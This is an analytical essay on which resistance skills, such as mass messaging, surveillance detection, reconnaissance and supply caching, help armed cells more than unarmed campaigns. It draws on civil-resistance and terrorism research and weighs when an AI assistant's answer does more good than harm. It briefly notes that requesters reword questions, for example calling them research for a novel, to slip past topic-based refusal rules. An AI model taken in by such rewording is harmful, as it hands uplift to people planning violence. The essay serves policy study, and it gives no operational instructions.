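# Which resistance skills help armed groups more than unarmed ones

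## What armed and unarmed resistance each depend on

Civil resistance is organised political struggle by unarmed people, who use protest, strikes, boycotts and non-cooperation against a government or an occupying power. Chenoweth (2021) writes in *Civil Resistance* that they fight "without directly harming or threatening to harm an opponent". Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) point out in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that such campaigns are still often highly disruptive, and that the great majority of participants have had no principled commitment to nonviolence.

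An armed cell is a small, secret group that prepares or carries out violence for a political aim. Its members may oppose the same government as the organisers of a strike, and the two groups need some of the same practical knowledge. Five skills make a useful sample of it:

- Mass messaging is reaching many people at once to inform, persuade or coordinate them.
- Evidence preservation is recording abuses and storing the record so that courts, journalists and the public can trust it.
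- Hostile reconnaissance is observing a place or person to prepare a harmful act against it. People who do this usually want to conceal it, so the concealment belongs to the skill.
- Surveillance detection is finding out whether one is being physically watched or followed.
- Supply caching is storing goods in secret, out of an opponent's reach, for later use.

Such skills are dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmless and harmful ends. Even hostile reconnaissance, which is harmful by definition, may involve much the same observation as a march steward walking the route the day before.

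Strangers now ask AI assistants about these skills. Someone who asks how to tell whether a car has been following her could be a reporter, a woman who has left a violent husband, a union organiser in a dictatorship or a member of an armed cell, and the assistant usually has only her words to go on. Resistance movements also have an interest in how assistants respond. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* reports that Chenoweth's team at Harvard has been studying whether AI tools might help movements develop strategies and find weak spots among a regime's allies, and the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page lists a project on AI and democracy movements. Refusing everyone would fail these movements as well as the reporter, but an assistant that helps everyone will eventually help an armed cell.

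An assistant could consider the skill a stranger is asking about rather than who the stranger is. Some skills may help unarmed campaigns so much more than armed cells, or the reverse, that the assistant could learn something from the topic alone. This would work only if the two kinds of struggle need different things.

### Numbers and defections

An unarmed campaign cannot defeat the police by force, so it has to change what the police, the civil service and the public are willing to do. Stephan and Chenoweth describe two ways this can happen. As more people join, they can put more pressure on a government that depends on their work and obedience. People inside the government can also change sides, and officials and soldiers find it easier to stop cooperating when the crowd has not threatened to kill them. Defecting to armed insurgents is riskier, since they may not spare a deserter.

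The standard example is Serbia in 2000, when crowds from all over the country converged on Belgrade to demand that President Slobodan Milošević leave power. Police officers outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on them. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that some of the officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Officers can recognise people they know only if those people protest in the open, where the officers can see them.

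Repression can also work against the government that orders it, an effect that researchers call backfire. When troops attack unarmed people, and audiences at home and abroad learn of it and judge it unjust, supporters of the regime start to disobey and new people join the campaign. Stephan and Chenoweth say this requires that the resisters not respond with violence and that somebody tell the audiences so. A campaign without messages and trustworthy records therefore loses much of the benefit of its restraint. Stephan and Chenoweth concede that backfire can also help armed groups, as when cruel treatment by British forces in Northern Ireland brought the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) more supporters, but they argue that this happens more rarely.

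Holmberg's *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (2023) repeats an estimate from Stephan and Chenoweth's article that defections by security forces make success forty-six times as likely. It is easier to believe that defections help than that they help this much, because soldiers also desert governments that are already falling. Large numbers of participants do not guarantee success either. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed after mobilising 3.5% of the population, a share that activists had come to treat as a threshold for victory.

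An unarmed campaign that hides from the public loses the recruits and defectors it needs. It may want to keep some of its planning private, but its main activity has to be visible, and it can usually survive the authorities knowing about it. For example, workers can announce a strike a month ahead and still carry it out.

### What secrecy costs an armed cell

An armed cell would not survive announcing its plans, because it depends on surprise as well as force. A few people can do great damage if nobody stops them first, but they are too few to withstand arrests and too weak to fight an army. To surprise their opponents, they must stay small and hidden.

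Staying hidden, however, makes it harder for leaders to control their members. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines how terrorist groups keep this control and whether the tools they use create weaknesses that governments can exploit. According to Marone's (2014) review, Shapiro argues that leaders have to delegate work to operatives whose aims often differ somewhat from their own. The operatives may want more violence, other targets or a share of the money. A business manager would check on them, but in a secret group the police might discover any report, receipt or meeting used to do so. Punishing a disloyal member is also risky.

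Leaders therefore face two trade-offs. To make sure money is spent well, they have to monitor how members spend it, and to direct violence at politically useful targets, they have to communicate with the people carrying it out. Both monitoring and communication endanger the group's security. How badly a group suffers depends on how far its members' wishes diverge, how selective its violence must be, how unsure operatives are about which attacks would serve the cause, and how much pressure the government applies.

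The evidence is better than one might expect for such a secretive subject. Shapiro drew on 108 memoirs by people associated with 40 groups since 1880, and on internal papers of al-Qaeda in Iraq that Coalition forces captured in 2007. The papers record quarrels over tactics and spending, and a growing bureaucracy. Shapiro had developed the theory before they became available, so they offer a fairly clean test of it. He also compared groups within the same conflict, in Tsarist Russia, Northern Ireland and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

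The Provisional IRA does not fit easily with the trade-offs Shapiro's book describes. Between 1976 and 1979 it made changes that included moving its military operations to a cellular structure and setting up an internal security squad. By Shapiro's own account, it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. He replies that such organisational innovations seem to be rare. Marone finds this reply too hasty and wonders whether the trade-offs are less rigid than the book maintains, which seems a fair question.

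Shapiro concludes that secrecy normally makes it too hard for a group to operate effectively on the scale of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before 2001, according to a review in Social Science Space (2015). He treats the organisation behind the September 11 attacks as an exception. His conclusion probably applies better to organisations than to the smallest cells. Three friends who share a flat have no distant operatives to supervise and no accounts to audit, so they avoid most of the problems Shapiro describes, though they also lack the money and trained people of a larger group.

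In either case, the cell needs secrecy to survive, so knowing how to delay discovery helps it a great deal. Attracting a large audience before the act has little benefit and could destroy it.

### Which method wins more often

Much of the public interest in civil resistance comes from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's comparison of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, in which 53% of the unarmed campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the armed ones. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) expands the argument of their earlier paper of the same title.

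The data include only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and sought to end a regime, an occupation or outside rule of a territory. The American civil rights movement is excluded because it sought reform. A campaign counted as a full success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak, so India's struggle for independence is classed as a partial success.

In later data, unarmed campaigns still succeed more often than armed ones, but both have been doing worse. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 565 campaigns that had begun and ended since 1900. About 51% of the unarmed campaigns and 26% of the armed ones succeeded. The success rate of unarmed campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of unarmed campaigns and only 8% of armed ones have succeeded. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements themselves, because average peak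 participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Race Maksimovic (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, instead stresses that regimes have adapted their repression and that the theory is "out of date".

Other measures look worse for unarmed campaigns. The Ash Center, which houses Chenoweth's lab, estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, though these are a narrower group than all unarmed campaigns. *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, an article by protest researchers reposted on the kolaking newsletter, reports that mass mobilisation was strongly associated with democratisation only from the early 1980s to about 2011. Before that period, it made rulers more likely to fall but did not make democracy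 more likely to follow. From the Arab Spring to 2019, the researchers find no systematic link even between mobilisation and the fall of regimes.

The original comparison is now in dispute too. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed it and concluded that the cross-national evidence gives "no clear basis" for saying that unarmed campaigns are substantially more effective. They found that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, that modest changes to the statistical models altered the findings, and that the results were sensitive to omitted variables. For example, if people tend to choose unarmed methods where a government is already weak, that weakness may explain the victories. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to address this problem by using outside factors that influence the choice of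 method but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Crabtree and Holbein consider the assumptions behind those models implausible and the estimates unstable. They add that their findings are not evidence that nonviolence backfires on the people who use it.

The exchange continues. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper, also with Stephan, titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". An older concern is which campaigns enter the data at all. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, raised the possibility that the compilers had overlooked less visible cases, then reproduced the original results and used simulations to examine how sensitive they were. For now it seems safest to treat the 53% and 26% as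 a description of the campaigns in the data, and to leave open how much of the gap the choice of method explains.

The sorting of skills assumes that unarmed campaigns, when they succeed, do so through numbers and defections. This would hold even if they won half as often as armed campaigns, because they have given up force and have little else to work with. Armed cells likewise need secrecy whether they win or lose, so the sorting does not depend on who is right about success rates.

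The comparison is also less informative about armed cells than people often assume, because its armed campaigns are mass insurgencies. Stephan and Chenoweth do not directly compare terrorism with unarmed resistance, though they cite Max Abrahms's finding that terrorists achieved their policy objectives only 7% of the time. The dispute could matter to a different argument, that helping unarmed campaigns draws people away from violence by offering them something that works better. That argument for having an AI assistant favour civil resistance is weaker than it was in 2011.

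### Open or secret, armed or unarmed

So far the contrast has been between an open, unarmed campaign and a secret, armed cell. Those are two of four possibilities.

| | Unarmed | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | The crowds in Belgrade who faced Milošević's police in 2000 | The Zapatistas, who seized towns in southern Mexico in January 1994 and publicly declared war on the government |
| **Secret** | The White Rose, students and a professor in Munich who secretly printed leaflets against the Nazi government in 1942 and 1943 | The Provisional IRA after its move to cells between 1976 and 1979 |

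The White Rose was a secret group that neither used nor prepared violence. Its members still had to know whether the police were watching them, and they had to hide paper and a duplicating machine. The Gestapo caught them in February 1943 and several were tried and executed, so being able to notice a follower mattered as much to them as to any IRA volunteer. The Zapatistas, by contrast, carried rifles but wanted the widest audience they could get, so mass messaging served them well.

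Groups also move between the table's categories. The Zapatistas organised in secret for about ten years before they appeared in public. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government met an unarmed uprising with military force, and the conflict became a civil war. Even a campaign that stays open and unarmed can have good reason to keep a membership list or a strike plan secret. Chenoweth describes governments that infiltrate movements, divide them from within and provoke them into violence before they have a broad base of support.

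Surveillance detection and supply caching may help secret groups more than open ones, whatever those groups intend. If so, judging a request by its topic is a problem, because an assistant that refuses to discuss these skills on the grounds that armed cells want them will also refuse unarmed secret groups like the White Rose. How serious that mistake would be depends partly on how many people of each kind are asking, which we can't determine from the history of four groups.

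## How to measure which side a skill helps more

If the developer of an AI assistant learns that members of armed cells ask about a skill far more often than union organisers do, that doesn't show that the skill helps armed cells more, or that the assistant should refuse to discuss it. A frightened cell might ask every day how to tell whether the police are following it, and still end up in prison. Even a cell that learns a great deal from the answers may be planning to burn an empty car rather than to kill anyone.

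It is therefore better to measure separately how likely each kind of group is to ask for instruction, how much the instruction improves its results, and how bad the resulting harm is. People often fail to distinguish these when they call a skill dangerous.

The lean of a skill is how much more one kind of group seeks it, or benefits from it, than the other. Lean in requests is the easier of these to define:

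L = P(asks | armed) / P(asks | unarmed)

L is the probability that someone planning political violence asks about the skill, divided by the probability that someone who isn't planning it asks. If L is 20, a planner is twenty times as likely to ask. If L is 1, both are equally likely to ask, so the topic gives no information about who is asking. If L is below 1, the skill tends to help unarmed people more.

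The denominator is an average across open campaigners and secret unarmed groups like the White Rose, so some unarmed people can badly need a skill even when its L is high.

### The decision rule

An assistant that can't tell its users apart has to give everyone who asks the same answer. On average it does more good than harm by helping if

N_u · p_u · b > N_a · p_a · h

Here N_u is the number of unarmed people who might ask, p_u is the chance that any one of them does, and b is the average benefit of helping one. N_a is the number of armed planners, p_a is the chance that any one of them asks, and h is the average harm from helping one. L is made up of the same p_u and p_a.

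b and h count only uplift, meaning what a person can do with help that they could not have done as well or as soon without it. So h already combines two of the three things to be measured. For example, if an answer raises the chance of an attack by one percentage point, h is a hundredth of the damage the attack would do.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 organisers and one armed planner, and that helping the planner does 1,000 times as much harm as helping an organiser does good (h = 1,000b). For skill A, 2% of organisers would ask and the planner has a 40% chance of asking. For skill B, 50% of organisers would ask and the planner has a 5% chance of asking.

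| Invented numbers | Skill A | Skill B | Skill A, if the planner can get nine tenths of it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers who ask | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Chance that the planner asks | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Lean in requests (L) | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Expected benefit | 200b | 5,000b | 200b |
| Expected harm | 400b | 50b | 40b |
| Answer | Decline | Help | Help |

The last column differs only in assuming that the planner could get nine tenths of skill A from a library or a friend, so the assistant would add only a tenth of the harm. The lean is still 20, but the assistant should now help.

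Dividing both sides of the rule by the right terms shows why. The assistant should help if

L < (N_u / N_a) · (b / h)

In the original example, the limit on the right-hand side is 10, so skill A is above it and skill B is far below it. When the planner has another source, the limit rises to 100. If h were a million times b, as it might be when the harm is a massacre and the benefit is an hour saved, the limit would fall to 0.01, and the assistant should decline even skill B, which organisers are ten times as likely to want. A skill's lean is therefore not enough to decide whether the assistant should help, because the limit depends on the sizes of the groups and on how large the harm and benefit are.

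The common argument that an assistant may as well answer because the information is already public holds in this example only if the other source is more useful to the planner than to the organisers. If the organisers could also get nine tenths of skill A elsewhere, the benefit would fall to 20b against a harm of 40b, and the assistant should decline. The decision therefore depends on which people a refusal would stop. A determined planner may keep searching when a busy organiser gives up, in which case refusing mostly hurts the organiser, but a careless planner may give up too.

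### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of armed planners among all the people who might ask a given question. It is about one in 10,000 in the example, and people tend to underestimate its effect. Although Skill A leans heavily towards violence, we expect 200 organisers and 0.4 planners to ask about it, so only about one asker in 500 is dangerous.

The odds that someone who asks about a skill is a planner equal L × N_a / N_u, where L is how many times likelier a planner is to ask than an organiser, and N_a / N_u is the ratio of planners to organisers. For a question about skill A to make those odds even, L would have to be 10,000. But a planner's chance of asking is at most 100%, so if 2% of organisers ask, L can't exceed 50. A question could identify a planner only if almost no peaceful people asked it.

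An assistant might still have reason to decline requests about skill A, because the rare planner could do so much harm. But it would have no reason to treat the person asking as a suspect. A developer who reported everyone who asked about skill A would report about 500 innocent people for each planner.

Nobody knows the base rate for any of these skills. Police records include only the planners who were caught, and surveys can't reliably count the rest because they have strong reason to lie. The number of unarmed people is uncertain too, since it should include reporters, stalking victims and novelists as well as organisers. With 50,000 organisers instead of 10,000, skill A would yield 1,000b of benefit against the same 400b of harm, and the assistant should help. Planners who suspect that the company keeps records of conversations may also never ask, which would lower p_a for the people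 the rule is mainly meant to guard against.

Developers can only partly reduce this uncertainty, so it is more important to know how much an answer would help armed groups and how much it would help unarmed ones.

### What instruction adds for armed groups

In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that militants need. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which a manual or a class can teach in explicit steps. Mētis is practical skill and cunning, which people develop through repeated practice in a particular place.

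Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenged the common view that online material lets terrorists train without camps or practical experience. It drew on court documents and 2007 interviews with 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including officials, journalists, Islamic activists and a few active or former militants. Kenney concluded that the internet spreads techne (abstract technical knowledge) well but is a poor substitute for mētis (practical knowledge gained through experience), and that militants in both countries kept making basic mistakes, even in attacks that killed many people.

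The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a shorter article by Kenney on the same research, gives two examples. The well-educated doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were less capable than the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport two years earlier. Two of the September 11 hijackers, whom al-Qaeda first meant to be pilots, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled to rent an apartment in California and learn English, let alone fly. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

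An armed cell can't easily fix this by practising, because practice exposes it to the police. Shapiro found that leaders of secret groups give up security to gain control, and according to Kenney their members give it up to gain competence.

This suggests that a written answer often helps an armed cell less than its content would imply, but the evidence is limited. Kenney chose his interviewees for their expertise rather than to be representative, and they mostly discussed Islamist militants, whom several of them considered less professional than the Provisional IRA. He is also somewhat inconsistent. In the report's summary he writes that the internet does not give terrorists the practical skill they need, but in the introduction he writes only that it is "not clear whether and how" it does. And in 2007 the alternative to a teacher was a manual or a web page. An AI assistant can answer follow-up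 questions about what went wrong, so it may close part of the gap between reading instructions and carrying them out. Uplift experiments with AI models try to measure this effect.

RAND, an American research organisation, approached the same problem by asking what a whole group must do to learn. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and his colleagues divide learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that it survives their arrest. Their main example is the Provisional IRA's development of mortars. The group obtained plans, but these weren't enough to produce a reliable weapon, and it improved by studying its own failures.

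A single answer from an assistant mostly helps a group acquire knowledge. The group still has to work out whether the answer applies to its own situation, though an assistant could help with that too if it would discuss the details. It is harder for outsiders to help a group distribute knowledge and, as Jackson and his colleagues point out, the police might intercept any message between members. In a very small cell, the person who asks may also be the one who acts, so the knowledge doesn't need to be distributed. Such a cell can use an answer sooner than a large organisation can, but it may lose everything it knows with one arrest.

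RAND and Kenney give different impressions of how well terrorists learn, probably in large part because they chose different cases. RAND picked five groups with a reputation for innovation and mentioned poor learners only in passing. One of these was Terra Lliure in Spain, which disbanded after about twenty years without building much support among the Catalans it claimed to champion. A typical armed planner is probably more like Kenney's militants than like the Provisional IRA. But the average h depends on damage as well as numbers, so a few capable groups could account for most of it.

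### What training adds for unarmed campaigns

The best data on the unarmed side come from *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2021). They collected 25,265 publicly reported incidents of foreign support related to civil society, covering 67 unarmed campaigns between 2000 and 2013, the earlier campaign against apartheid in South Africa, and five countries that had no such campaign at the start of the study. They then compared the support with what happened in the 68 campaigns.

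Most kinds of support had mixed results. Direct funding for movements, for example, was associated with lower participation. Only training was consistently associated with better results. When activists had received more training in the five years before a campaign, the campaign tended to be larger, suffer fewer deaths and remain nonviolent, and security forces were more likely to defect. Training during a campaign's peak was associated with more participants and with success.

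Training may appear to work because foreign organisations choose movements that are already likely to win. Chenoweth and Stephan reply that trainers could not have foreseen most campaigns years in advance, so the results for early training make them more confident that the effect is real. This partly addresses the problem, but trainers may still prefer countries with lively unions and student groups, which would later produce larger protests with or without a workshop. The published comparisons for early training do not adjust for other differences between countries, and Chenoweth and Stephan say their results are correlations and can't establish causes.

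The sample is also very small, with only 109 training incidents (0.43% of the total), fewer than two per country or campaign. Chenoweth and Stephan ran several hundred statistical models and reported the patterns that held up across many of them. This is better than reporting only the best-looking model, but the patterns could still be due to chance. Crabtree and Holbein criticised Chenoweth and Stephan's earlier comparison, so an independent reanalysis of these data would be reassuring too.

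Even if training does help, an assistant might pass on some of the tactics but would not introduce activists to allies, which may matter more. In March 1999, for example, Slovak activists who had worked on voter participation met 35 people from Serbia, Croatia, Ukraine and elsewhere at a seminar in Bratislava. Participants could learn how the Slovaks had run their campaign, and they also met one another. Chenoweth and Stephan think such relationships and the chance to plan together may matter more than the skills taught. Egyptian activists likewise said that workshops led by Serbians, Ukrainians and South Africans had helped them build coalitions and imagine new tactics.

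We can't estimate b and h from the evidence on the two sides because it has no common unit. Kenney interviewed people about individual plots, while Chenoweth and Stephan counted workshops and compared whole campaigns. The evidence does suggest one difference that seems likely to hold quite widely. Organisers of an open campaign can rehearse a march, make mistakes and try again, while an armed cell risks arrest every time it practises. The same written advice should therefore help the open campaign more. A secret unarmed group doesn't have this advantage, since it also has to practise without being noticed. The difference is also smaller for skills that people can use straight after reading about them, because those skills take less practice.

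### Two existing ways to weigh uneven use

Governments have long faced a similar problem with weapons. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how a state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, even though nobody intends to attack. He argued that this dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and also when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four possible situations. The most dangerous is the one in which attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

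Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones is similar to lean, because both concern what an observer can infer from a choice. Whether offence or defence has the advantage is more like the comparison of b and h. Jervis treated these as separate variables, and the decision rule does the same. A question might be a strong sign of an armed planner even if answering it would add almost nothing to what the planner can do, and answering a question that everybody asks might occasionally lead to a disaster.

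Montgomery (2006) pointed out in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that if defence has the advantage, every state will want defensive weapons, including states that plan to attack later, so acquiring them reassures nobody. Similarly, wanting a skill that is useful to almost everyone reveals little about a person.

The comparison fails because a request is much easier to change than a fleet. A state needs years and a lot of money to build a fleet, and its neighbours can usually see what it has built. Someone who asks an assistant a question can reword it in a few seconds and say that it is for a novel. Anyone who writes a rule based on topic must therefore expect armed planners to word their requests to get around it.

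Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, start from this problem in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). In one of their examples, two requests asked for identical actions but began with different preambles, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that developers should judge what a request would accomplish and ignore its stated purpose. They propose that experts rate each request on five properties, most of which have a counterpart in the decision rule.

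| Property | What the experts judge | Nearest part of the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | The uplift in h |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | The uplift in h and in b |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | The damage in h |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | b |
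| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders would make such a request | N_u · p_u |

The properties can distinguish between requests that fall under the same topic. Linder and colleagues compare two requests about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a specialised network device. Three standard classifications of cyberattacks put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as common among legitimate users and low in risk, and the other as rarer, riskier and requiring more expertise. Requests within each of the five resistance skills could differ in the same way. For example, "surveillance detection" covers both a question about whether to call the police and a request to plan a route, and these may not favour the same side.

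The framework has no term for N_a · p_a, the number of attackers who would ask. Linder and colleagues add up the benefit across all legitimate users but assess harm for a single response, arguing that a few capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the damage. This is more cautious than the decision rule when attackers are rare, because it doesn't discount harm for their rarity. For future versions, they suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use, and say that the ratio of offensive to defensive requests might matter more than the defensive frequency alone. That ratio is similar to lean but also includes the base rate. It equals L multiplied by N_a / N_u, so it can be tiny even for a skill that leans heavily towards attackers.

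The frequencies are also the weakest part of the framework. Linder and colleagues call these ratings highly subjective because experts base them on their own work experience, and recommend using collected data instead. They add that rarity is only a weak sign of malice, since many legitimate tasks are rare. Judging one request at a time also lets an attacker split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues accept this limitation and say that developers also need controls that work across many requests.

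Companies that run assistants could replace some of the guesses with counts from their own records. The counts would improve estimates of how often people ask about a skill a good deal, but estimates of L much less, because the records show what people typed and not what they did afterward. For physical skills such as caching or reconnaissance, historical cases are a better guide to which groups depended on the skill more and what they gained from it, though they can't show how often each group would ask an assistant about it.

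## Mass messaging

Mass messaging is the easiest of the five skills to study from outside. Phone companies and radio engineers know where a signal reached, so researchers can compare those places with the ones it missed. Four studies, three in Africa and one in Iraq, have done this. Better communication was associated with more protest in one, more insurgency in another, more killing in a genocide in a third and fewer attacks in the fourth. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears once we look at what a message has to do before people act on it.

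### How a message becomes a crowd

Many people who want a government gone stay at home because they expect everyone else to do the same. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) calls this a coordination problem. Each person would join a protest only if enough others came to make arrests unlikely. People who learn that the government has rigged an election have a reason to march, but they still don't know whether others will join them.

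The size of the crowd then depends on what proportion of the group each person needs to see join before joining too. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this proportion the person's threshold. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will act even if nobody else does. Other people may need to see 80% or 90% of the group join first, and some will never join.

Small differences in thresholds can have large effects. Suppose ten people work in an office, and each will walk out in protest after seeing a certain number of colleagues do so. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 leaves first, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all ten have left. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person leaves and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting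 for at least two people. The protest shrinks from ten people to one, even though opinion in the office is almost the same.

A message can make the second protest happen. Ana and Ben, the two people with a threshold of 2, will each go only if the other does. If both went, the other seven would follow one at a time. A leaflet under each door might not be enough, because Ana wouldn't know that Ben had one. Even if she saw his, she wouldn't know whether he knew about hers, and he won't go unless he expects her to. An announcement they hear together in the canteen removes this doubt. It creates what Chwe calls common knowledge: everyone knows the message, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

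People seem to respond to whether information is common knowledge, even though they don't consciously work through endless layers of who knows what. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants chose between a guaranteed profit from working alone and a larger one available only if a partner also chose it. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or each learned them privately. They risked only a little money, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a dictatorship, where people risk prison.

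People also can't be sure that others who have heard the call will come, because promising to attend takes almost no effort or risk. A small early march is better evidence because the marchers have accepted some danger, and pictures of it can persuade people who would have ignored another appeal.

Willing people still have to turn up together, so the message needs a time and a place. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the writer Yascha Mounk that people who lack full common knowledge can often still coordinate on an option that stands out. For a protest movement, that option might be the main square on the anniversary of a massacre.

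### Why a cell gains little from publicity

Members of an armed cell also have to coordinate, but they can do it by talking in a room. Chwe points out that news travels slowly through a group of mutual friends, but that such a group is good at creating common knowledge because each member knows what the others know. Five conspirators who meet every week therefore have common knowledge without the public announcement that a campaign of thousands needs.

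Publicity would also multiply the number of people who could betray a plan. Suppose that each person who learns of it has a one in 1,000 chance of telling the police, independently of the others. The risk of betrayal is then about 0.5% if five members know and over 99% if 5,000 followers know.

### Phones, protest and rebellion in Africa

The clearest evidence that communication increases protest comes from *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020). The economists combined maps of basic (2G) mobile coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with the locations of protests reported in the news. Phones might have arrived first in cities, where people protest more anyway. To account for this, they used the fact that lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Lightning had no link with protest before mobile phones were available, which supports their view that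 it affected protest only through phones.

The economists found that phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. *Liberation Technology*, their own summary for Microeconomic Insights, reports that when growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head increased by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the measure of protest. Organisers therefore have little reason to expect a message to work where people have little to complain about. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media.

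Manacorda and Tesei also used surveys to see why phones mattered. People with coverage responded more strongly to economic conditions, which suggests that they were better informed. They also responded more strongly to their neighbours' participation, as we would expect from Granovetter's thresholds, which suggests that they found it easier to coordinate. Each of these two responses accounted for about half of the effect.

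Armed groups in Africa also seem to have benefited from phone coverage. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) divided the continent into 10,674 squares about 55 km across and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of such violence. Coverage added half a percentage point in the simpler models, and one to three points in models that took better account of differences between countries.

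Pierskalla and Hollenbach argue that phones help rebel leaders supervise their fighters and coordinate units that are far apart. They also think rebels gain more from phones than protesters do, because people in a city can spread the word in other ways. But this second claim is theoretical, and they found that phone coverage was also associated with more protests, riots, strikes and other unrest.

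Pierskalla and Hollenbach's estimate of how much phones increase violence is probably too high. Reporters are more likely to hear about violence in places with phones, so some of the apparent increase may come from better reporting. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that they counted only events in which somebody died, which are harder to miss. The critics Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann doubted that reporting could explain the whole association but thought the true effect was probably substantially smaller. Manacorda and Tesei's news data may have the same problem, though they got similar results from surveys that asked people whether they had protested.

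### Fewer attacks in Iraq

In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found that phones reduced insurgent violence in Iraq. They compared monthly changes in the number of phone towers in 63 districts between 2004 and 2009 with attacks that Coalition forces recorded. In their strictest model, an increase of one standard deviation in towers predicted about 10% fewer attacks the next month. That estimate is marginally significant, and the effect faded after about two months.

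The second comparison is more convincing. Some towers brought a signal to new areas, while others mostly added capacity where people already had one. Attacks fell by about 40% of their average level around the towers that brought new coverage, but showed no similar fall around the others. If the only reason for the fall was that companies built where violence was about to decline, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

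Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason is that residents could now report insurgents without being seen speaking to a soldier. The occupation authorities had budgeted nearly $10 million for a mass-messaging campaign to advertise a hotline for such tips. The decline was largest in Sunni areas, where insurgents had been best able to punish informers. Phones also made it easier to track insurgent leaders, but that should have worked in all areas. Their explanation fits the pattern well, but nobody outside the military can test it directly because the records of tips are secret.

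### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

These three studies measured phone coverage, and people mostly use phones to talk to someone they know. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied mass messaging in the strict sense. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages, more or less at random, so he could compare reception with the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village.

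By one estimate, RTLM's broadcasts caused about 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide, or 10% of all participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered rather than radio itself. RTLM also increased militia violence beyond the villages it reached, adding about 16,000 militia members and accomplices in neighbouring villages, compared with 6,000 through direct exposure. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential local people, who then recruited others face to face.

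The 10% estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. A reception map shows who could have listened to RTLM, but not who did, and listening habits may have differed between villages for reasons the map doesn't capture.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who controlled the channel | Could civilians inform on the people using violence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacorda and Tesei | Mostly phone companies | Hardly relevant, since protesters acted in public | More protest during downturns |
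| Pierskalla and Hollenbach | Mostly phone companies | Yes, but many governments could do little with the information | More organised violence |
| Shapiro and Weidmann | Phone companies, with Coalition forces monitoring calls | Yes, to forces able to act on it | Fewer insurgent attacks |
| Yanagizawa-Drott | Allies of the government behind the genocide | No, because the authorities supported the killers | More killing |

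The difference between Iraq and the rest of the table fits what the previous sections said about secrecy. Better communication hurts fighters when their neighbours want to inform on them and someone competent receives the tips. Otherwise, it still helps fighters coordinate, with less risk of exposure.

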